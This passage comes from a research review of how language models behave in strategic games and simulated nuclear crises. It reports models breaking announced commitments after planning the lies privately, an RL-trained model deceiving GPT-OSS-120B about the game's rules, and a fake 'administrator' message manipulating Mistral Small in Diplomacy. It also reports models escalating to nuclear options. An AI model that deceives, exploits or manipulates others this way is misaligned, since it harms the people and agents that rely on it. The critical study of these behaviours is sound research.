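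Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation, but this mostly holds for Anthropic, whose four larger models all fall between 69.0% and 71.5%. The ranges for OpenAI's models (1.5% to 53.7%) and Google's (8.3% to 56.8%) overlap almost completely. Affonso also warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but the paper's own figures show defection rising from about 50% to 94%, which is less than double.

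### Too forgiving or too unforgiving?

Older studies seem to disagree about whether models forgive defection too readily. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do. But in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 never cooperated again with an opponent that defected once and then cooperated in every later round. *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) found similar behavior over five rounds, even when the prompt told GPT-4 to be fair. After a round in which it cooperated and its opponent defected, GPT-4 cooperated only about 2% of the time.

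These results can all be true, because a player may cooperate readily until someone defects and then never cooperate again. The studies also used different models and prompts, and wording alone can change how often a model cooperates. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses a prompt that describes the model as a human with limited ability to work out the best strategy.

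Refusing to forgive also earned GPT-4 more points against that particular opponent, who would cooperate whatever happened. Defecting against such a player earns 5 points a round, while cooperating earns 3. In one version, the prompt told GPT-4 in advance how the opponent would behave, and it still always defected, which was the best response. Refusing to forgive loses points against an opponent who would return to cooperation if the model did, because both players then get 1 point a round instead of 3.

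### Training an opponent against GPT-OSS-120B

Piche and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to beat GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI that stayed fixed throughout. None of the earlier opponents had learned to beat a particular model.

In Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, then both secretly claim a number of coins. If the claims add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims. The game then reveals both hands and both claims.

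The players earn the most together if they report their hands truthfully and give every coin to the player with the winning hand. That produces 100 points a round, or an average of 50 each, since each player has the winning hand half the time. If both always claim all ten coins, each gets five, which are worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. The table also shows what a greedy player could gain from a fair one.

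| Strategies | First player's average per round | Second player's average per round |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest and fair | 50 | 50 |
| Both claim everything | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| First claims everything, second is honest and fair | 52.5 | 25 |
| First also convinces the second that its own hand always wins | 55 | 0 |

Under complete deception, the victim would lose 50 points a round and the deceiver would gain only 5, because the deceiver often takes coins that are worth little to it.

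Qwen did badly at first, but after roughly 50 training steps it began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, and its reward rose while its opponent's fell. In some conversations, Qwen misstated which hand beats which and claimed the coins on that basis, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim. In one example from Piche and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning dealt with arithmetic and did not address the possibility that the other player might be lying.

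The result held on average over three training runs, each taking about 56 hours on one graphics processor. A single run against GPT-5 Nano showed the same pattern after roughly 150 steps. This is good evidence that a much smaller model can learn to exploit a larger one, and that the larger one loses points as a result.

Both targets ran at low reasoning effort, which limits how much a model thinks before it answers. The false claim contradicted the ordinary rules of rock-paper-scissors, so a little more thought might have exposed it, but Piche and colleagues did not repeat the experiment at a higher setting. They also had no version of GPT-OSS-120B from before its own reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show whether that training made it gullible.

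### Advantage Alignment

Training a model with reinforcement learning to maximize its own points doesn't make it a good partner. When Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models against copies of themselves, all of them became greedy. In the prisoner's dilemma, their payoffs started above the level for mutual defection and gradually fell to it. In Trust-and-Split, they learned to report their hands honestly but claim every coin.

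Advantage Alignment changes what the training rewards, so that the model learns to reciprocate. An "advantage" here is how many more points a player earned from a given round onward than in other games that started with the same random hands. Ordinary training makes a move more likely if the player's own advantage $A_t$ is positive. Advantage Alignment adds a term that includes the opponent's advantage $B_t$:

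$$\text{credit}_t = A_t + \beta\gamma\, B_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A_k$$

The sum measures how well the player did in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting most. The number $\gamma$ sets how quickly older rounds lose weight, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the whole term. In an example where both are 1, a generous move loses the player 1 point and gains the opponent 1. If earlier rounds went well and the sum is +2, the credit is $-1 + 2 = +1$, so training makes generosity more likely. If they went badly and the sum is −2, the credit is $-1 - 2 = -3$, and training discourages it.

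The method requires the opponent's points only during training. The model also plays half its training games against earlier versions of itself, which stops it from adapting only to its latest behavior. The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split for three kinds of Qwen agent. The greedy agents learned from their own points, and the cooperators learned from the sum of both players' points.

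| First agent | Second agent | First agent's points | Second agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Against a greedy agent, Advantage Alignment scored only 1.3 points less than a greedy agent would have, while the cooperator scored 10 points less. Advantage Alignment also scored far higher against copies of itself than greedy agents did against copies of themselves. Piche and colleagues then trained a new Qwen agent against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, as they had against GPT-OSS-120B. The new agent found no way to exploit it and learned to cooperate.

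That comparison favours Advantage Alignment, because its agents had practised this game and GPT-OSS-120B had not. But practice can't fully explain the result, because the cooperators had also practised and lost heavily. Greedy agents are also hard to exploit, so Advantage Alignment's achievement is resisting exploitation without giving up the gains from cooperation.

Advantage Alignment is still unreliable. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play. If those two averaged 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. When Piche and colleagues trained another model, Olmo 3 7B, with the same settings, all three runs failed and the model produced malformed text. Simply prompting a model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did worse than Advantage Alignment in the games about dividing items.

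### Steering an opponent that is still learning

GPT-OSS-120B could not change its weights in response to being exploited. Learning from its losses might make a model safer, but it also lets an opponent influence what the model learns. In opponent shaping, one learner chooses its moves for their effect on the other's learning.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested this with two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a very small model from Google. One copy, the ordinary learner, updated its weights after every 20-round game to earn more points. The other, the shaper, updated only after five such games, so its reward included the effects of its play on the opponent's updates. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes, while the opponent saw only the last round.

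| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent learned to keep cooperating while the shaper defected almost every time. Always defecting would have guaranteed the opponent 1 point a round, so training to earn more points left it worse off than that fixed rule would have. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the opponent could have guaranteed itself an average of zero by choosing heads or tails at random. Giving an ordinary learner the shaper's extra record of past outcomes did not produce the same effect, so the shaper's advantage came from how it learned.

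Shaping can also help both sides. In the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, pairs with a shaper averaged 3.96 points each, compared with 1.30 for ordinary pairs.

These experiments were much simpler than a negotiation between large models. Each game had two players with two choices each, every move was a single token, and the players couldn't talk. Shaping also required the opponent to update its weights on the games it played against the shaper. A model whose weights stay fixed between releases can't be shaped this way unless its developer later trains it on its conversations with the shaper.

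### Saying one thing and doing another

Qwen's false claims about the hands came from training against one target. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for lies in models with no such training. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, and played six games in groups of five, for ten rounds each. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group, heard the others' announcements and then chose its actual move. A program could detect a broken announcement by comparing it with the actual move, and could call the break premeditated if the agent had already written it into its plan.

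How often a model broke its word depended on the game. Claude never did so in one game but did so 61.9% of the time in another, and GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 15.3% to 96.7%. In more than 90% of cases in the groups that broke their word most, the model had already written in its private plan that it would lie. The model wrote this plan on request, so it may not show how the model reached its decision.

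Models that broke their announcements didn't always deceive or harm anyone. In the diner's dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive meal. Everyone gets 3 points if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one. Groups of GPT-5.2 announced cheap meals, ordered expensive ones and got 2 points each. They rated each other's trustworthiness at about 1 out of 5, so the lies deceived nobody. Groups of Llama broke their announcements just as often, but they announced expensive meals and ordered cheap ones, and got 2.99 points.

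Mixed groups did produce a victim.

| Llama's companions | Llama announces | Llama's points per round | Each companion's points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four GPT-5.2 agents | First | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Four Claude agents | First | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| Four GPT-5.2 agents | Last | 0.23 | – |
| Four Claude agents | Last | −0.10 | – |

Llama could have guaranteed itself at least 2 points by always ordering the expensive meal. The payoffs imply that, when it announced first among Claude agents, it ordered the cheap meal in about half the rounds, while the Claude agents almost always ordered the expensive one. The loss lasted all ten rounds, even though Llama saw after each round what every agent had said and done.

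Shi and colleagues think that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while the other two models treat them as non-binding. Llama did worse when it heard everyone else's announcements first, which supports this. Among copies of itself, however, it heard announcements of expensive meals and still ordered cheaply, which doesn't support it. Llama may have some tendency to order cheaply whatever the others say. The gap between a model and its companions was largest in this game. Among Claude agents, Llama ended up 2.60 points a round behind even when it announced first. The gap was at most 0.45 points in a game about paying into a shared pool, and below 0.40 in three others.

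### Promises in Diplomacy

Diplomacy gives players more room to lie. Seven players command the European powers before the First World War, negotiate in private, and then issue orders to their armies at the same time. They don't have to keep their promises. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness, built with the company Good Start Labs, that lets ordinary language models play without special training.

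One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises made by a model playing France, and a second copy checked whether that model's next orders broke them. Four models played eight games each. The table shows the share of each kind of promise that the models broke.

| Model | To defend or not attack | To stay neutral | To attack together | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
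| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues interpret this as strategic behavior, with models keeping the promises that restrict them least. Incompetence could produce the same pattern. A player can stay neutral by doing nothing, but supporting an ally's army requires the exact order, and the game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid. The judges counted a failure to act as a broken promise and, unlike Shi and colleagues, did not compare promises with a private plan. It is also unclear how reliable the judges were. Three copies of GPT-4o at different temperatures agreed only moderately on 50 messages (a kappa of 0.5), and agreement between copies of one model doesn't show that they are right.

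Mistral Small was the most clearly manipulated model. In a separate experiment, it played six powers that all regarded Turkey as an enemy, while another model played Turkey and tried to win them over by an assigned method. Lies improved a power's rating of Turkey in 11% of cases, and a message posing as an administrator's command did so in 31%. Appeals to reason, empathy and fairness had little effect. Any move away from "enemy" counted as a success, even to "unfriendly". Each trial covered only one phase of negotiation and measured only the ratings, so the experiment doesn't show whether Mistral Small lost territory as a result.

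## How do models behave in simulated crises?

In a simulated crisis, as in Diplomacy, players can make promises and threats before acting simultaneously, but their options include using nuclear weapons. Two studies from 2024 tested earlier models in such simulations.

Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five models run invented countries in simulations of eight countries each. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases an arms race ended in nuclear use. Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* describes what appears to be the same study more starkly, reporting that all five models were willing to recommend nuclear weapons. Both accounts can be true, since all five models could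 have been willing to recommend nuclear weapons but rarely done so.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis that had no nuclear options. There were 214 experts, according to the newsletter writer skyresearch in *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?* Jensen and colleagues report that the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and that the models' choices shifted when the scenario changed. The two newer studies below have no human players for comparison.

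### The rules of Payne's crisis game

In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, as leaders of two opposing fictional nuclear powers. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once. One state had more and better nuclear weapons, while the other had a much larger army.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, then forecast the opponent's next action. It then publicly signaled what it would do and privately chose its actual action. Neither side could see the other's choice before making its own.

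The models chose from 30 options, which Payne adapted from an escalation ladder by the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Each option had a value, but the models saw only the descriptions.

| Value | Options |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return to pre-crisis positions |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven diplomatic, economic and military steps, up to all-out conventional war |
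| 125 to 350 | Nuclear warnings, deployments, a test explosion, a threat against the opponent's forces |
| 450 | One tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 575 and 725 | Nuclear attack on a homeland base; multiple tactical strikes |
| 850 and 950 | Threat to destroy major cities; final warning before a strategic strike |
| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The side with the higher action value gains territory in proportion to the gap. A lead of 5 points ends the game immediately. Otherwise, the side with more territory when time runs out wins.

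The two largest threats are an exception, counting as only 350 until one side has used a tactical nuclear weapon. If one side threatens cities (850) while the other fights an all-out conventional war (100), the gap is 250 before anyone has used a nuclear weapon and 750 afterwards. The rules therefore reward using a small nuclear weapon before threatening to use large ones, although it is unclear whether the models knew this.

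Any action at 125 or above can also escalate by accident. The chance is 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation, and an accident moves the action up one to three rungs. Only the side that has the accident learns that it was unintended.

### What the models expected from each other

The table shows how far the forecasts were from the opponents' actions, in ladder points. The bias is the opponent's action minus the forecast, so a positive number means the opponent showed less restraint than the model forecast.

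| Model | Forecasts | Average error | Bias | Within 50 points | Too low by 200 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 190 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | about 280 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 180 | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

GPT-5.2 tended to expect too much restraint and Gemini too little. When GPT-5.2 forecast too low, it missed by 135 points on average, less than Claude (172) or Gemini (179), so its bias came from how often it forecast too low.

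The average errors are a poor ranking of skill because each model faced different opponents. For example, GPT-5.2 played a 40-turn game against a copy of itself in which neither side went above 125, so it made about 80 easy forecasts that Claude never had to make. The rungs are also much further apart at the top of the ladder, where being one rung off can add 150 points to the error.

Accidents may explain part of the bias, since no forecaster could have known when one would happen. There were 46 accidents among roughly 658 actions, and Payne seems to have compared the forecasts with the actions as altered by any accident. If an accident added 200 points on average, accidents would raise the average bias by about 14 points, which is too little to explain all of GPT-5.2's +43.

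Payne also asked the models to rate their confidence in each forecast as high, medium or low, but his tables don't show whether the high-confidence forecasts were right more often. The tables therefore measure the forecasts' bias and accuracy, but not their calibration.

### Gemini names the danger

A model can notice a danger and still forecast something milder. In one game about fear of a first strike, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly made threats that it didn't carry out. On the fifth turn, Gemini wrote that this "crying wolf" behaviour might hide the real move to a strategic strike, but it still forecast a nuclear threat against its forces (350). GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning (950), an accident raised this to all-out nuclear war (1000), and the game ended.

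Payne concludes that Gemini saw the danger but could not integrate it into its forecast. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because Gemini had to name a single action. A forecaster who gives a strike a 20% chance should still name another action if that action is more likely. Only a probability for each option would show whether Gemini gave the danger too little weight. In addition, GPT-5.2 chose only a threat, though a graver one than Gemini expected, and the accident escalated it to a strike.

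Claude made a clearer mistake in a 12-turn standoff with GPT-5.2. On turn 11, Claude led by 3.98 points and needed 5 to win outright. It wrote that GPT-5.2 seemed reluctant to use nuclear weapons but that desperation might change this, then forecast a nuclear test explosion (250). GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities (850) and won by knockout. In this case the low forecast probably did hurt Claude, since choosing a higher action would have narrowed the gap that decides territory.

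### Who won, with and without a deadline

Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, stated in the prompts. The table leaves out the three games that models played against themselves. The intervals show the range of true win rates consistent with each result.

| Model | Wins, open-ended | 95% interval | Wins, with deadline | 95% interval |
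|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 54% to 100% | 2 of 6 | 4% to 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 0% to 60% | 6 of 8 | 35% to 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 1% to 81% | 3 of 8 | 9% to 76% |

The reversal between Claude and GPT-5.2 could be luck, because there were so few games. If deadlines made no difference, a change at least as large as GPT-5.2's would happen about 6% of the time, and so would one at least as large as Claude's. The two changes aren't independent evidence, because six of the games were between these two models. Claude won all three of those games without a deadline and lost all three with one.

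GPT-5.2's behaviour changed more clearly than its results. Including the game it played against itself, it took an action at 450 or above in one of its five open-ended games and in all eight of its games with deadlines. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Attributing the change to the deadline is harder because each deadline came with a particular scenario. The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers. In one game with a deadline, the prompt warned of an imminent nuclear attack and included the statement "Success requires decisive nuclear action". Another prompt told the model that its government faced destruction and that it had to consider all options. GPT-5.2 may have responded to these instructions rather than the time limit.

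Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two. He says GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, when the game did not enforce the deadline. Those rounds would be the right comparison, but they are not among the 21 games and he gives no results for them.

Escalating late was also good play under these rules. An opponent can't respond after the final turn, as in the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and a player who is behind will lose anyway. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2's restraint steadily cost it territory. Payne suspects that human-feedback training produced this restraint.

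No model chose any of the eight concessions. The most conciliatory action they took was returning to pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times (6.9% of all actions). Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming, but the rules explain much of it, and refusing to concede is not a strategic failure in this game. A state that chooses a lower action than its opponent loses territory, and the scoring doesn't reward ending the crisis. The alliance prompt also warned that backing down would make allies defect.

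### All-out war by accident

Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a first-strike game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident raised its chosen action. In the first-strike game described above, it chose 950, one rung below all-out war, so an accident of any size was enough to reach it. In a game about regime survival, it chose multiple tactical strikes (725), and an accident raised this by three rungs, the maximum.

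Four of the paper's footnotes describe GPT-5.2 as choosing all-out war, but the main text and two other footnotes attribute both cases to accidents. In *Shall we play a game?*, a summary for his university's website, Payne (2026) also counts a couple of accidental strategic strikes and only one deliberate one.

The correction changes the interpretation of the regime-survival game, which Payne presents as a case where GPT-5.2 built a reputation for restraint and then exploited it to strike. On the last turn, GPT-5.2 signalled 725 and chose 725, but the game recorded 1000. According to the paper's detailed description of the turns, Gemini could not see that signal until the turn was over, so the surprise was GPT-5.2's change from earlier turns.

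The accidents may also have affected the results. Both happened on the last turn of a game against Gemini. GPT-5.2 appears to have won both games, but we can't tell whether it would have won without the accidents. An appendix lists the steps of each turn with the territory calculation before the accidents, which would mean that they came too late to change the score, but it doesn't give the score that GPT-5.2's own choices would have earned. GPT-5.2's three wins over Claude did not involve all-out war.

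*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a LessWrong post, criticises the accident rule because it only makes actions more aggressive, and points out that the paper's charts count the altered actions as the models' behaviour. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. A fairer summary would report the models' choices separately from the changes the game made to them.

### Nuclear use in 95% of games

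Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, or 20 of 21. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself.

The number of games in which a nuclear weapon went off could be somewhat lower than 20, because Payne counts any action at 450 or above as tactical nuclear use, including the threats at 850 and 950. He notes that models made such threats three times when nobody had yet used a tactical weapon.

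The figure also counts a game in full if either side crossed the line even once. According to the LessWrong post, which bases its number on the paper's charts, even the most aggressive model took an action at 450 or above in at most 11% of its turns. Both figures can be right because the two sides have about 31 chances per game, on average, to cross the line.

Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made the opponent back down. Opponents chose a lower next action after 25% of actions at 125 or above and after 18% of those at 450 or above, though an appendix gives the second figure as 14% (4 of 28). Because backing down loses territory in the simulation, these rates are weak evidence about whether nuclear threats would deter a real government.

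### One decision at a time

The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI has no opponent, score or correct answer. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. In each escalation scenario, the model recommends one of five options to a named country: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Eight models answered each of 9,514 prompts five times, with the options in a new random order each time.

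Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8% of answers for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7.

These rates look far lower than Payne's partly because they are measured per decision instead of per game. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games with 31 decisions would include at least one. The rules and the opponent's escalation could account for much of the remaining difference. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so a difference between models can't explain its restraint in one and its nuclear escalation in the other.

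The benchmark also separates some influences that Payne's scenarios combine. Each escalation prompt had a version with added sentences saying that the country's survival was at risk and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. These sentences raised the share of nuclear threats and strikes by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change. GPT-5.2 therefore responds to talk of existential danger, but the effect on a single decision is much smaller than the change between its games with and without deadlines.

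Changing the country made a larger difference. On average, models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. These differences may reflect the countries' nuclear doctrines rather than bias. Pakistan, for instance, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts. This share ranged from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24% of prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often (1.9%).

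This instability is another reason for caution about the crisis tournament, where a different choice on one turn could change the rest of the game. It is also a problem for anyone seeking advice, because an official who asks only once will not know that the model might have recommended the opposite on a second try.

A model's restraint in a crisis also didn't predict how restrained it was in other scenarios. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

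### From an invented crisis to real advice

*AI goes nuclear* (2026), a news report, says that a senior researcher at the RAND Corporation questioned whether the design of Payne's game itself encouraged escalation. The rules support this criticism because they define victory in terms of territory, which gives models a reason to value it.

Suppose a disputed region is worth $V$ to a country, a nuclear war would cost it $L$, and escalating leads to such a war with probability $p$ but otherwise wins the region. Escalating is better than giving up the region only if

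$$(1-p)V - pL > 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p < \frac{V}{V+L}$$

If the war would be 99 times as bad as the region is good, $p$ has to be below 1%. Under the accident rule, a final warning at 950 has at least a 5% chance of becoming all-out war, so a leader with these values should never give one. The game's score doesn't count destroyed cities. Both sides lose some forces in nuclear combat, but on the last turn that no longer matters.

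Play that looks good in the game could therefore be terrible advice, and GPT-5.2's restraint could be good advice even though it led to losses. Payne assumes that the models were trying to protect their state's security, with territory or power as a proxy, but acknowledges that the code does not state this explicitly. Without a clear goal, we can't say whether the restraint was a failure.

The forecasting bias measured in the game also can't simply be subtracted from a model's forecasts about a real government. GPT-5.2 predicted more restraint than its opponents showed, but those opponents were Claude and Gemini, playing a game that rewards escalation. Real leaders have avoided using nuclear weapons in every crisis since 1945, so the same prediction might be more accurate for them.

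Some of the models' apparent personalities came from the prompts. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman" because it presented its unpredictability as a deliberate tool. But the profile of one of the two leaders said he was unpredictable and had a style that was "Intuitive with bravado", and Gemini repeated that phrase when describing itself. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its distinctive style. GPT-5.2's behaviour supports this, since it had the same profiles and never used unpredictability as a strategy. The models probably do differ, but their explanations of their own behaviour are weak evidence of what caused it.

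Payne also argues that the taboo against using nuclear weapons does little to restrain the models. As skyresearch points out, he had no human players for comparison and did not vary the wording of the prompts. People who play a game for territory may also use nuclear weapons more readily than real leaders would. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives some indirect support for the realism of such simulations. It describes other AI simulations in which nuclear first use tended to come when conventional defeat looked imminent, and its author had reached similar conclusions from tabletop exercises. This agreement is only about when nuclear use becomes likely, not how often it would happen.

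Payne is concerned with models that advise human strategists and with lower-level combat decisions. He does not suggest that anyone will give a model control of nuclear weapons. According to TechSpot's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, he also stressed that the study does not prove that current systems are dangerous.

An adviser can suggest options that neither study offered. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 14 of 24 answers about arms control. All 14 of the arms control answers proposed conditional cooperation. In the crisis game, a state could withdraw or propose a ceasefire, but the rules didn't let the two sides agree to a mutual withdrawal. The models' refusal to concede therefore doesn't show that they would advise a government to reject such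 a deal.

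## Is human-feedback training the cause?

Payne suspects that human-feedback training made GPT-5.2 too restrained, but a tournament between finished models can't show what caused their behaviour. To identify the cause, researchers would need to train the same base model with and without the suspected reward, then have both versions play the same games against the same opponents. If the version trained with the reward lost more, the reward would have caused the extra losses. Comparing a base model with its finished version is a weaker test, because several training stages separate the two.

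Few published studies come close to the stronger test. Some studies follow a model through successive stages of training, but they measure cooperation, repeated mistakes or predictions of human choices. None of the studies below trains an opponent to exploit each version of the model.

### Cooperation before and after post-training

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of open models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, at three stages: the base model, the instruction-tuned version, and a later version trained with RLHF, DPO or GRPO, depending on the family. Copies of each version played seven social dilemmas with each other for 200 rounds, seeing no more than the last two or the last forty rounds.

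In the donation game, each of three players can pay a cost $c$ to give a benefit $b$ to each of the other two. In the public goods game, players contribute to a pool, which the game multiplies and shares equally. In the volunteer's dilemma, one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone, but every volunteer pays a cost. The table shows average cooperation when models could see forty rounds.

| Game | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference or reward training |
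|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Donation | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 76% | 47% | 40% |

The finished models cooperated much less than the base models, which is the opposite of what we would expect if post-training mainly made models agreeable. Most of the drop happened during instruction tuning, before any preference or reward training.

Groups scored fewer points when they cooperated less. In the donation game, a player who gives loses $c$, and the other two players gain $2b$ in total. If everyone gives with probability $p$, each player gains an average of $p(2b - c)$ per round. When $2b$ was $2.4c$, the base models gave 54% of the time and gained $0.76c$, while the finished models gave 12% of the time and gained $0.16c$.

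The base models may have been choosing almost at random, since they gave about 54% of the time whether the total benefit was 2.4 or 1.1 times the cost, so they weren't necessarily better players. Against two players who never give, a player who gave at that rate would lose $0.54c$ per round, while one who gave 10% of the time would lose $0.10c$. Post-training therefore made these models worse partners for their own copies, but possibly harder to exploit.

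Post-training also changed how models responded to a longer history. Across six of the games, showing forty rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by 1.2 points for base models, 8.1 points after instruction tuning and 10.9 points after the last stage. The extra 2.8-point drop from the last stage could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from a drop of 6.9 points to a rise of 1.2.

The effect of reinforcement learning also doesn't always go in the same direction. Liu and colleagues followed the Nemotron family through seven training stages and found that a round of reinforcement learning on following instructions, which came after RLHF, raised cooperation again. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) found a similar reversal outside games, in how often OLMo-3, an open model, favoured steps such as gaining resources or power as a means to its goal. The rate was 25%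 after instruction tuning, 38% after DPO and 46% partway through RLVR, but the paper's counts imply only about 12% at the end. A researcher who tested just two of these versions could have concluded that reinforcement learning raised the rate or that it lowered it, depending on which two.

Habits from instruction tuning can also survive later training. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traced quirks that Tülu 3 had learned from its instruction examples. The later DPO and RLVR stages strengthened some of these quirks and weakened others, with no clear pattern, but generally did not remove them. A fault in a reinforcement-trained model may therefore come from the examples it imitated during instruction tuning.

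### Failures that base models already have

When a model makes an illegal move, the harness usually adds the move and an error message to the conversation, then asks again. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, tested whether this record stops small models from repeating the move in Connect Four, Othello and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. On average across eight instruction-tuned models, the record made the failed move about four times as likely per token. A neutral message saying the game had received the move had almost the same effect, so the models seem to have copied the move from the text.

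Four of the eight models showed the effect clearly, and one showed the opposite. The effect also depended on the move, since the record made a move less likely if the model had already been likely to choose it. A model that always picked its most likely token still repeated 38% of those moves.

Gumaan then followed the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 from base model to finished model. The base model already tended to repeat failed moves, and preference training with DPO removed most of that tendency. This result covers only one type of failure in one small model.

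An older comparison gave a mixed result. *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (Herr, Acero and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama-3-8B and its instruction-tuned version on single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The prompts called the moves A and B and varied which letter came first, which one meant cooperation, and whether each player cared about its own gain or the common gain.

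The base model chose mainly by the order of the letters. Order also influenced the tuned model, but so did the stated preference, which pushed it towards a particular letter even though the letters changed meaning between prompts. The base model did not show this second bias, although its biases were stronger overall. The tuned model had apparently learned to pay attention to the instruction without always working out which move would satisfy it. Both models had to answer without reasoning first, so the result may not hold for models that reason.

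### Base models predict people better in long games

A player also needs to anticipate what the other side will do. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested how well 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predicted 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games. People bargained over a sum of money, decided whether to trust a seller's claims, negotiated a price, and played two repeated games with fixed payoffs.

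For each decision, the researchers showed a model the game up to that point and recorded the probability it gave to each choice, such as "accept" or "reject". In each pair of models, the one whose probabilities correlated better with people's choices won. The researchers dropped a comparison if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the listed choices, or if both models predicted poorly. They also ran the test on one-shot games and on choices between two lotteries.

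| Decisions | Base model predicted better | Post-trained model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Trusting a seller | 32 | 4 |
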